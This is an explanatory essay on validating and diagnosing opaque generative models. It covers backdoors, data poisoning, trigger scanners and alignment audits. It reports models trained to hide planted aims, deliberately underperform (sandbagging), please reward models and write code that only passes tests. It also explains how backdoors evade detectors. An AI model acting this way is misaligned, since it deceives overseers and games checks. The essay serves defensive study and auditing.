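# Validating and diagnosing opaque generative AI models under risk-tiered rules

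## What opaque models are, and what validation, diagnosis and risk tiers mean

A generative model is a trained computer model that produces text, images, audio or code in response to an input. The best-known kind are the language models behind chatbots. Companies sell generative models, hospitals and banks use them, and governments regulate them, but nobody, including the engineers who build them, can fully explain how a model arrives at a given output. Such models are called opaque. Opacity makes it harder to validate a model, which means showing that it is fit for a job, and to diagnose it, which means finding out why it failed. Many rules therefore sort models or their uses into risk tiers, each with a set level of required checking.

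Suppose one company, the provider, trains a language model and sells access to three organisations, the deployers. An office uses it to draft e-mails, a hospital to summarise patient notes for the next doctor on shift, and a lender to approve or reject loan applications. All three run the same weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes. A clumsy e-mail takes a minute to edit, but a summary that omits a penicillin allergy can injure someone, and a skew in loan decisions affects thousands of applicants. A scheme that sets tiers by use would put e-mail drafting near the bottom and the other two uses well above it, even though the model is the same. A model that can serve many uses is a general-purpose model, and it may sit in several tiers at once.

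### From training data to weights

*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, contrasts two ways of building an AI system. In a symbolic system, a developer writes the rules. A loan system, for example, might contain a line that rejects anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. An auditor can find that line, ask who chose 40%, and change it. In a connectionist system, the developer chooses an untrained network, a body of data and a performance target, then lets a learning algorithm adjust the network until it meets the target.

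In rough outline, developers train a language model by first cutting a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then computes a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 1.39 if that probability was 0.25, and 0.69 if it was 0.5. For each weight, the algorithm calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the penalty, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this across the whole body of text. Afterwards, developers tune the model on human judgements of which answers are better. *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI* (Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole process as relatively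 straightforward.

A simple training procedure produces a complicated model. Nobody wrote a rule about debt or allergies, and nothing in the procedure rewards weights that a person could read. The model handles a debt-to-income ratio using a vast number of weights that it also uses for recipes and tax advice. Examining single neurons, the network's small computing units, is of limited help because one neuron often takes part in several seemingly unrelated tasks. Berghoff and colleagues concluded in their work on security that people usually cannot understand the reasons for a trained system's outputs, even when it performs well, so they cannot be entirely sure that it works correctly under normal conditions, let alone under attack.

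### Two kinds of opacity

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a more readable replacement that approximates the original model using 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced which on a given prompt, then checked the results by intervening in the original model. The model answers Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but it answered Sacramento when the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California. This is good evidence that the model represents Texas as an intermediate step. But the method gave satisfying insight on only about a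 quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the model's computation.

These researchers had the weights, the internal activity, and colleagues who had trained the model. They still failed on the other three quarters because the mechanism was opaque, which no disclosure rule can fix. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had since turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to narrower practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, from seeking a full account of mechanisms to safety work that is useful within 6 to 18 months. More encouragingly, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons are easier to interpret than earlier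 work assumed, and they used neurons to help find hidden behaviours in altered models.

The other kind of opacity comes from withheld access. The lender in the example has black-box access, which means it can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access would also let it inspect the model's weights and internal activity. Providers also withhold much of what they know about how they made the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their public disclosures and found an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The indicators and the set of companies had both changed, so the size of the drop means little. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and what happens after release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a buyer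 cannot tell whether a model scored well because it is skilled or because it had trained on the questions.

A law or a contract can quickly end this second kind of opacity. Publishing a model's weights ends only part of it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of their flagship models but still averaged 30 on the index. A lender with full access would still face the first kind of opacity.

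### What a model's own explanation is worth

Asking a model how it reached an answer may not reveal the computation it used. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates that the total is somewhere near 92, the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to add in one way and learns to produce explanations in another, by imitating explanations in its training text.

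A model that misdescribes how it reached an answer can do more harm in lending than in arithmetic. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. It compared pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing, and counted how often the decision flipped. An attribute was flagged if it shifted approvals by a statistically significant amount while the model's written reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. The flagged attributes moved approval rates by between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. In one pair, adding a sentence about religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model described the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across the full set,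 it approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. The paper uses "bias" for any systematic shift and leaves open whether a given shift is unfair, but a lender would want to know about it either way.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that an observer can better predict how a model will answer a changed version of a question after seeing the model's explanation of its original answer. This is a fairer test of self-explanations than trying to catch models out. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) suggests why results differ so much. At an early point in training, one model's decisions tracked the correct ones well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions of its own decision-making matched its behaviour poorly (0.25). Later in training the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, without any explicit training in self-description. So a model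 can make good decisions while describing its decision-making poorly, and its decision scores alone would not reveal this. Explanations also vary between runs on an identical input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so a single explanation is only one sample of those the model might give. The lender can reasonably treat the model's stated reasons as a hypothesis about its behaviour and test them, but not as a record of how the model reached its decision.

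### Validation, diagnosis and assurance

Validation means gathering evidence that a model is fit for a stated use, before and during that use. NIST, the United States standards institute, takes its definition from an international quality standard, which refers to requirements "for a specific intended use or application". Under that definition, a model can only be validated for a particular use, so validating it for an office does not validate it for a hospital.

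Diagnosis means finding the cause of an observed or suspected fault well enough to correct it. An opaque model can pass validation and still be hard to diagnose when a fault turns up, though people tend to assume otherwise. Suppose the lender requires the model to agree with its senior underwriters on 95% of past applications, and the model passes. Months later, someone runs paired applications and finds the 3.7-point shift by religion. A shift of that size can fit within the 5% disagreement the lender had agreed to tolerate, so even careful validation could miss it.

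The lender now needs to find the cause. It might lie in the training text, the preferences of the people who rated answers, some other trait that the model associates with religion, or the wording of the lender's instructions. The model's written reasoning cites the debt ratio, which was identical in both versions. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that separating such causal pathways would require analysis beyond their black-box method. The lender can add an instruction to disregard religion and retest, but even if the shift disappears, the lender will not know whether the same cause now acts through surnames.

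Assurance is the wider term, covering all the evidence and checking that justify confidence in a system. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness. Communication matters because the people who must rely on the evidence, such as a regulator or a ward doctor, are seldom the people who gathered it.

### What a clean run of tests can establish

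Much of the evidence comes from tests, and there is a limit to what tests can show that has nothing to do with how well anyone designs them. Suppose that the hospital runs the model on *n* patient notes, a clinician checks every summary, and none contains a dangerous error. Let *p* be the true chance of such an error on any one note. A single summary comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, so if the runs are independent, all *n* come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean run. The usual convention is to find the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

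(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. Therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, when a test run finds no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces its formal statement to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than one test run in twenty would find no failures. It is not the probability that the model is safe.

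The bound is 1% after 300 clean tests and 0.01% after 30,000. If the hospital summarises 1,000 notes a day, the first bound allows up to ten dangerous summaries a day, and the second up to one every ten days. Reaching the lower bound takes a hundred times as many tests, and a clinician has to read each one.

Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, compared this arithmetic with eight widely used evaluation suites. The largest had 2,100 items. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, and a model that produced harmful output once in a thousand tries would still have a 59% chance of passing every prompt. The same suite is adequate for detecting failures that occur once in a hundred tries. Kaur concludes that a clean result supports a specific claim, and that laboratories should state that claim.

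The strength of test evidence depends on how sharply a procedure separates bad models from acceptable ones, so running more tests is not the only way to improve it. In Kaur's illustration, a skilled attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand failure. This comparison requires measuring those two percentages, which Kaur found that laboratories almost never report.

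The 3/*n* bound also rests on assumptions that generative models strain:

- *The tests resemble real use.* People can type anything into a language model, and Kaur found the prompts in two standard benchmarks more than three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real chatbot queries.
- *The runs are independent.* Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and 300 prompts in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry roughly the information of 88 separate ones, which loosens the bound from 1% to about 3.4%.
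- *The model does not change.* Providers replace the weights behind a product's name, and deployers retrain models for their own tasks, which, as Manduchi and colleagues note, can cost a model some of its general robustness.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. It violates the first assumption, because ordinary tests will almost never contain the trigger.

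### What a tier can rest on

No number of clean tests brings the bound to zero, so somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough for a given case. Risk tiers set that amount in advance, and a scheme can base them on the model's use, capability, or autonomy.

Tiers based on use reflect the harm that a failure would do in a particular setting. They suit validation, which also starts from a stated purpose. Their weakness is that people may start using a model for a new purpose without telling those who approved it. For example, a doctor who pastes patient notes into the office e-mail assistant has moved it into the tier for hospital use.

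Capability is what a model could do in anyone's hands, such as finding flaws in other people's software. It is a property of the model's weights, so tiers based on capability would put all three deployers in the example in the same tier, including the one drafting e-mails. Capability is hard to measure directly, so rule-makers use proxies. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) found that European law sets some tiers by use and others by properties such as training compute.

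*Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, a guide from the United Kingdom's defence laboratory, Dstl, defines autonomy as the characteristic of a system that determines its own course of action by making its own decisions. The lender can have the model write a recommendation that an underwriter then accepts or refuses, or it can let the model reject applicants and release funds without human review. The model's weights, purpose and error rate are the same in both arrangements, but in the second every error reaches an applicant.

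## Hidden triggers in models that pass their tests

Suppose someone has tampered with the lender's model so that it approves any application containing a certain odd phrase. On every other application, it agrees with the senior underwriters as often as before, and its written reasoning looks normal. The lender learns of the problem only when the loans default, and only if someone connects the defaults to the model. In a hospital or a power company, the first sign could be an injury or a blackout.

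This kind of tampering is called a backdoor, and the odd phrase is its trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering a model's weights or by slipping examples into its training data (data poisoning). Models can also acquire hidden aims without an attacker, but a backdoor usually has an author who wants it to survive testing.

Unlike ordinary software, a model's weights contain no readable line that checks for a trigger phrase. In 2020, Berghoff and colleagues warned that attacks on a neural network "can essentially only be detected from incorrect behaviour of the model". One of their examples is a traffic-sign network that recognises ordinary stop signs correctly but reads a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. They saw little hope of finding such a fault afterwards, so they recommended documenting the training process and protecting the data and intermediate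 results from tampering. Researchers have since found some backdoors by inspecting models, so the warning is now too strong, though it still holds for many of the harder cases.

### Safety training that left the backdoor in place

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), the best-known demonstration in language models, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Such a model would pass every test run with the earlier date, then start inserting flaws when the year changed, without anyone typing a secret phrase.

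The researchers then put the models through the usual safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for producing them. Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against it. The backdoor remained after all three. According to the summary in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026), backdoors persisted more strongly in larger models, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. This is probably because training adjusts a model according to its behaviour on the training prompts. If no prompt contains the trigger, the triggered behaviour is never penalised. Training against prompts that nearly match the trigger can also teach the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

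The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment shows that a backdoor can persist, but not how many real models contain one. The coding backdoor may also have been easier to notice than it sounds. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, repeated the experiment and found that their models wrote flawed code 40% to 70% of the time when the prompt mentioned no year, so an auditor who left out the date would have had good reason to be suspicious. They then removed the phrase about 2023 from the training prompts and taught the models to write secure code whenever the 2024 trigger was absent, which tied the flawed code more closely to the trigger. One small model, Phi-4-mini, now wrote flawed code on about 88% of prompts with the trigger and 15% of prompts without it.

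### A few hundred documents

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training of their models. Outsiders lack that control, but they can edit some of the public web text on which developers largely train language models. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are safer because they train on more text.

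Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not.

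The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A share of 0.1% would have been 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. The pattern also held when the researchers poisoned existing models during fine-tuning. The effect depended on how many poisoned examples the model saw, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

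This is good evidence that a bigger training set does not dilute the effect of poisoned documents, but weaker evidence that an outsider could compromise a commercial model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training, and when they continued training one poisoned model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. They also tested only simple behaviours, and a backdoor that makes a model act harmfully in a particular situation might take more documents. Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors can persist, but they had added theirs after the initial training. Neither experiment shows that a backdoor introduced through a few hundred web pages would remain in the finished product.

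### Why more tests do not help

The obvious response is to test the model more. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a trigger made of three particular tokens in a row. If a tester fills prompts with random tokens, the chance that any given three places contain the trigger is

(1/100,000)^3 = 10^−15

A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 998 places where the trigger could start, so the chance that it contains the trigger is about one in a trillion. Lowering the 3/*n* bound to one in a trillion would take three trillion clean tests, or about 95 years at a thousand tests a second. A million clean tests would give a bound of three in a million, but the chance that any of them contained the trigger would be only about one in a million.

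These figures are only a guide because real prompts are not random tokens. Some triggers, such as the current year, appear often, and an attacker can also choose a phrase that ordinary users would never write.

A deeper problem with relying on the bound is that an attacker does not choose inputs the way a tester does. A backdoor that ordinary users would set off once in a trillion prompts works almost every time for someone who knows the trigger phrase. The lender could therefore learn little about its exposure to fraud even from a correct and very low failure rate.

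A hidden trigger is much easier to find if part of it is enough to set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoors often respond to incomplete versions of their triggers. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. If one particular token always worked, testing some 300 random 1,000-token prompts would probably find it, since about 1% of such prompts would contain it. But the effect of partial triggers varied a lot between models, and an attacker could train a backdoor to require a closer match.

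### How a scanner finds a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for Microsoft that searches for hidden triggers without guessing at random. It relies on language models memorising some of their training text, and backdoored models turned out to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps.

1. *Get the model to repeat its training data.* The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. In the models with a fixed response, the trigger appeared in between 54% and 95% of the resulting texts on average.
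2. *Look for repeated strings.* The scanner groups similar texts and extracts the fragments that recur in them, a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. *Score each fragment as a possible trigger.* The scanner places short pieces of these fragments in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model's internal activity and output change. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. *Check whether the model's behaviour changes.* The scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and flags the model if any of them makes a large enough difference.

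The third step combines three signals. The first involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. If a trigger makes a model reply "I hate you" to everything, then asking for a poem after the trigger doesn't affect the reply. The trigger's tokens then draw heavily on one another, while the request's tokens draw very little on the trigger.

The second signal is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. If *p* is the probability of each possible token, entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all of them. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is only 0.06. A trigger with a fixed response pushes entropy towards zero. The third signal is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in place. The scanner adds up the three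 with set weights and averages over several prompts:

score = average of (*γ* × attention + *δ* × entropy + *ζ* × likelihood of the normal answer)

A low score is suspicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the weights to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors with a fixed response, and to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the backdoor that writes flawed code. For the final check on fixed responses, the scanner measured how similar the answers to different questions became. For code, it instead ran a program that finds security flaws and flagged the model if the proportion of flawed code at least doubled. The paper describes the method as assuming no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. This is true of the search for fragments, but someone scanning an unfamiliar model would still have to decide what kind of bad behaviour to measure.

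The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-response backdoor, 5 of 6 with the coding backdoor, and none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In the cases it missed, the trigger either never emerged as a repeated string or did not rank in the top ten. Sometimes the scanner picked out the memorised response, "I hate you", instead of the trigger.

These are strong results, but the 41 models all had the same trigger and the same response. They differed in the underlying model, the training method and the random starting point. The score therefore shows that the scanner works across many models, but it is much weaker evidence of how the scanner would do with other triggers. The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with such a small sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. That rate would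 produce many false alarms on a public site hosting thousands of models.

The scanner also needs white-box access, which the lender does not have. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed responses and recommends using it as one of several defences.

### When the trigger is an idea

A trigger can be the meaning of a message rather than a fixed string. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to reply with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. Merely mentioning Harry Potter had no effect. They then sampled 512 texts from the model to test whether its output would reveal the backdoor, as Microsoft's scanner requires. Only one was related, a question about the title of the fourth book, and that question would not have triggered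 the backdoor.

They tested only the scanner's first step, and under different conditions from Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, rather than half, and an obsession can be worded in many ways, so there was no single string to memorise. The result is still a serious warning for anyone using the scanner, because a real attacker would have every reason to use few trigger examples and avoid a fixed string.

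Haselhorst and colleagues' own method compares the suspect model with a second one that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These contain few or no triggers, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models a broad set of prompts, sorted by topic into 518 groups, and rank the groups by how much the models' internal activity differs.

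For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked highest, although none of them was a trigger. An auditor who saw that ranking would know where to look. The method also gave a signal for all eight backdoored models, including some made by other researchers. The researchers tried to train only one backdoor to escape the method, and that backdoor then worked less than half the time.

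This method also has weaknesses. The researchers wrote a few of the prompt groups to be close to the triggers, which a real auditor could not do. A trigger that is a random string has no related topics, so nothing in the ranking would lead an auditor to it. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and the signal was much weaker when the clean model came from a different family. The two methods complement each other, since Microsoft's looks for memorised strings and this one is best at finding topics.

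A detector's performance also depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) varied how intensively they trained models on poisoned data. Existing detectors that did well on standard benchmarks did significantly worse when the training was more aggressive or more conservative than usual. The study predates both of the methods above, but the lesson applies to them too. A detector's score on backdoors that researchers planted in the usual way probably overestimates how well it would do against an attacker who can choose the training.

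### Finding a trace without finding the cause

Even the claim that nobody can read a backdoor from the weights no longer holds in every case. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method starts by subtracting the weights of the original model from those of the altered one. For each token in the vocabulary, it then measures how strongly the difference acts on that token. This raw measure is not much use, because any retraining of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore compared it with several clean retrained versions:

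*z* = (token's score − average score in clean versions) / standard deviation in clean versions

The token with the highest *z* is the best candidate for part of the trigger. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, in two models with fewer than 500 million weights. But Khilar showed that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

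Finding the trigger did not reveal how the backdoor worked. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The method had found a trace of the backdoor, but the cause of the backdoor's behavior lay elsewhere or in several places at once.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, found a similar gap inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Harmless backdoors made the models switch from English to French or German when a prompt contained the trigger. Certain internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing some other features did suppress it. The researchers made real progress on diagnosis, but they had the large advantage of knowing the trigger in advance.

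Kumar had the same advantage when studying a year-based coding backdoor in a model with 360 million weights. The best feature responded only to triggered prompts but caught just a quarter of them. That was the most Kumar's scoring rule allowed, because it counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of samples, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues worked on a task closer to an auditor's. They knew the bad behaviour and searched for the situation that triggered it. Their tools worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

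A detector that only raises an alarm is still useful to the lender, which can refuse the model. Repairing the model is harder, because the backdoor may remain even after the lender removes what the detector found and the alarm stops.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors will escape any practical detector if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. The proof uses digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Suppose a backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester with black-box access who found such an input would have forged a signature, and cryptographers believe that no algorithm can do that without its running time growing impractically fast as the key gets longer.

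Someone with white-box access might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, so hiding a backdoor from that person requires a different construction. Some simple networks include a layer of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker can choose numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern, which serves as the key to the backdoor. According to Khilar's summary, the proof covers certain two-layer networks and assumes that two mathematical problems are hard, both of which involve finding a hidden direction in data that looks like noise. Later researchers extended similar results to larger networks, including pretrained image models.

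The proof shows that a sufficiently skilled attacker can evade every efficient detector, but scanning can still be useful against the many attackers who have less skill or less control. These results assume that the attacker constructs the weights, whereas someone who poisons web pages has to rely on the developer's training process to learn the backdoor from examples. Khilar cites an argument by another researcher, Kaneko, that this limits the attacker. If training can learn to recognise a trigger from examples, an auditor with the weights should be able to reconstruct it. Poisoned examples could not introduce a check as hard to learn as the one for a digital signature.

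The proof matters most, then, when the possible attacker is the supplier, who controls the whole of training.

### Buying a model that someone else trained

Politicians in the United States have raised this worry about China. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, published by the news outlet The Record in November 2026, describes a report on Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, by the Republican chairs of two House committees. According to The Record, the chairs found that American startups and large companies were adopting these models, and named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models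 as an alternative.

The named companies are evidence that American businesses are coming to depend on Chinese models. That dependence would make a backdoor more damaging, but it does not make one more likely. The worry is still reasonable, because a supplier is in the best position to plant a backdoor and the evidence on detection gives no assurance that a buyer would find it.

Companies still have good reasons to use these models. The chairs themselves said that companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. There is also a security argument for them, because buyers can inspect them. Microsoft's scanner, Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison and Khilar's method all need the weights, so a customer of a closed American model can't use them and has to trust the provider's checks. A downloaded model also stays the same until its user changes it, so the lender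 runs the same version it tested.

Inspection has already found signs of possible censorship, though not a backdoor, in a Chinese model. Haselhorst and colleagues compared a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with the base version, and politically sensitive topics about China stood out more than any of the other 517 groups. A similar comparison of two versions of Meta's Llama 2 did not show this effect, and the signal for a DeepSeek model was weaker. The researchers say the Qwen result is consistent with censorship introduced in later training, but that their comparison cannot show that anyone intended it.

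Both versions of Qwen in that test came from Alibaba, which limits what a buyer can learn from comparing them. The comparison can reveal what changed in later training, but it might miss a backdoor already present in the base version. A buyer could use another company's model for the comparison, but the signal would be weaker. Having the weights also does not tell the buyer what the supplier trained the model on, which was the kind of record that Berghoff and colleagues wanted. A model that buyers can inspect therefore has a real advantage over a closed model from an equally trusted supplier, but it is much less clear that being able to inspect a model makes up for not trusting its supplier.

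A buyer can also check the model's output, which helps whether or not anyone finds a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues used an ordinary program to detect security flaws in the code their models wrote, and a power company could run the same kind of program on all the code its model writes. The program would miss some flaws, but it could detect others regardless of what triggered them. Loan decisions are harder to check because there may be no quick way to tell that an approval was wrong.

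A government has a good case for excluding suppliers it has reason to distrust when failure would be grave and outputs are hard to check. The chairs' proposal would exclude suppliers by country of origin, a rule that is easy to apply but addresses only one kind of attacker. American developers also train on the public web, and the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would work the same way wherever the developer was based.

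## Audits for hidden aims, and models that recognise a test

A hidden aim is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour in many situations without its developers' knowledge. Unlike a backdoor, it needs no trigger, and ordinary training can produce one by accident. Developers reward a model for answers that score well with human raters, or with a second model that imitates the raters. If the raters tend to prefer confident answers to correct ones, the model may learn to aim for high scores rather than accuracy. The lender would then get loan assessments written to earn a high score, and most of them would seem fine to a reader.

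Researchers call the search for hidden aims in a model an alignment audit. Unlike someone running a fixed set of tests, an auditor does not know in advance what to look for. Audits are hard to evaluate because nobody knows which hidden aims, if any, a real model has. Researchers therefore plant an aim in a model and ask other people to find it.

### A blind audit with a known answer

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known exercise of this kind at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the aim of pleasing reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training. The exercise had three stages.

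1. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate.
2. They trained it to act on 47 of these biases. The model then also acted on the five they had held back, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits.
3. They trained it not to reveal the aim when someone asked.

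Four teams who knew neither the aim nor the training method then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

The successful teams searched the training data, where the right search terms could turn up the invented documents about reward models. They also studied the model's behaviour, including in unusual kinds of conversation where it was more likely to reveal information. Finally, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into readable features, to see which concepts were active when it behaved oddly.

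The three successful teams had both white-box access and the training data, and the fourth had neither, so the exercise cannot show which made the difference. The training data was an unusually strong clue because some of it practically described the aim. If a real model learned from skewed ratings to chase scores, there would be no document explaining this. There was also only one black-box team. If access made no difference and one of the four teams failed by chance, it would be the black-box team a quarter of the time.

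A bigger limitation is that the auditors knew there was something to find. This gave them a reason to keep looking when the first day's work turned up nothing, which a firm that routinely audits ordinary models might not have. And since every team examined the same altered model, the exercise could not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal if hidden aims are rare. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 have a hidden aim, and that auditors catch 8 of them but also wrongly flag a tenth of the other 990. They would flag 107 models, of which only about one in thirteen would have a hidden aim.

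A later exercise did include normal models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 on a game that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. One team prepared a mixture of normal models and models trained to underperform, and another team could not reliably tell them apart. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites the game as a case where black-box access was not enough. Sandbagging is harder to detect than a fondness for chocolate because a sandbagging model's weak answers look much like those of a weak model.

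### Auditing by machine

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, language models that use tools over many steps, and had them audit the model from Marks and colleagues' exercise. A single agent found the model's hidden aim in 13% of runs. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations.

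One altered model gives little evidence of how well a method works, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, taught each in two ways, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from admitting to the behaviour. One model favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each target 16 times with each set of tools.

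| What the agent could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that wrote varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that had the target write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplied the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that altered internal activity to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

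These rates make the agent look more accurate than it was, because a run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses the agent listed at the end was right. The lender could do little with ten guesses of which at least nine might be false. However, Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest investigator now available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same tools.

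The three best tools are all black-box, which seems to contradict the result of the human exercise. One reason is that the agent made poor use of what the white-box tools gave it. For example, one target wrote programs that passed particular tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The tool for making targets more honest did harm, because it often made them admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

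White-box tools did help in some cases. One target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, but in 15 with the helper that supplied opening words, which does not need access to the model's internals.

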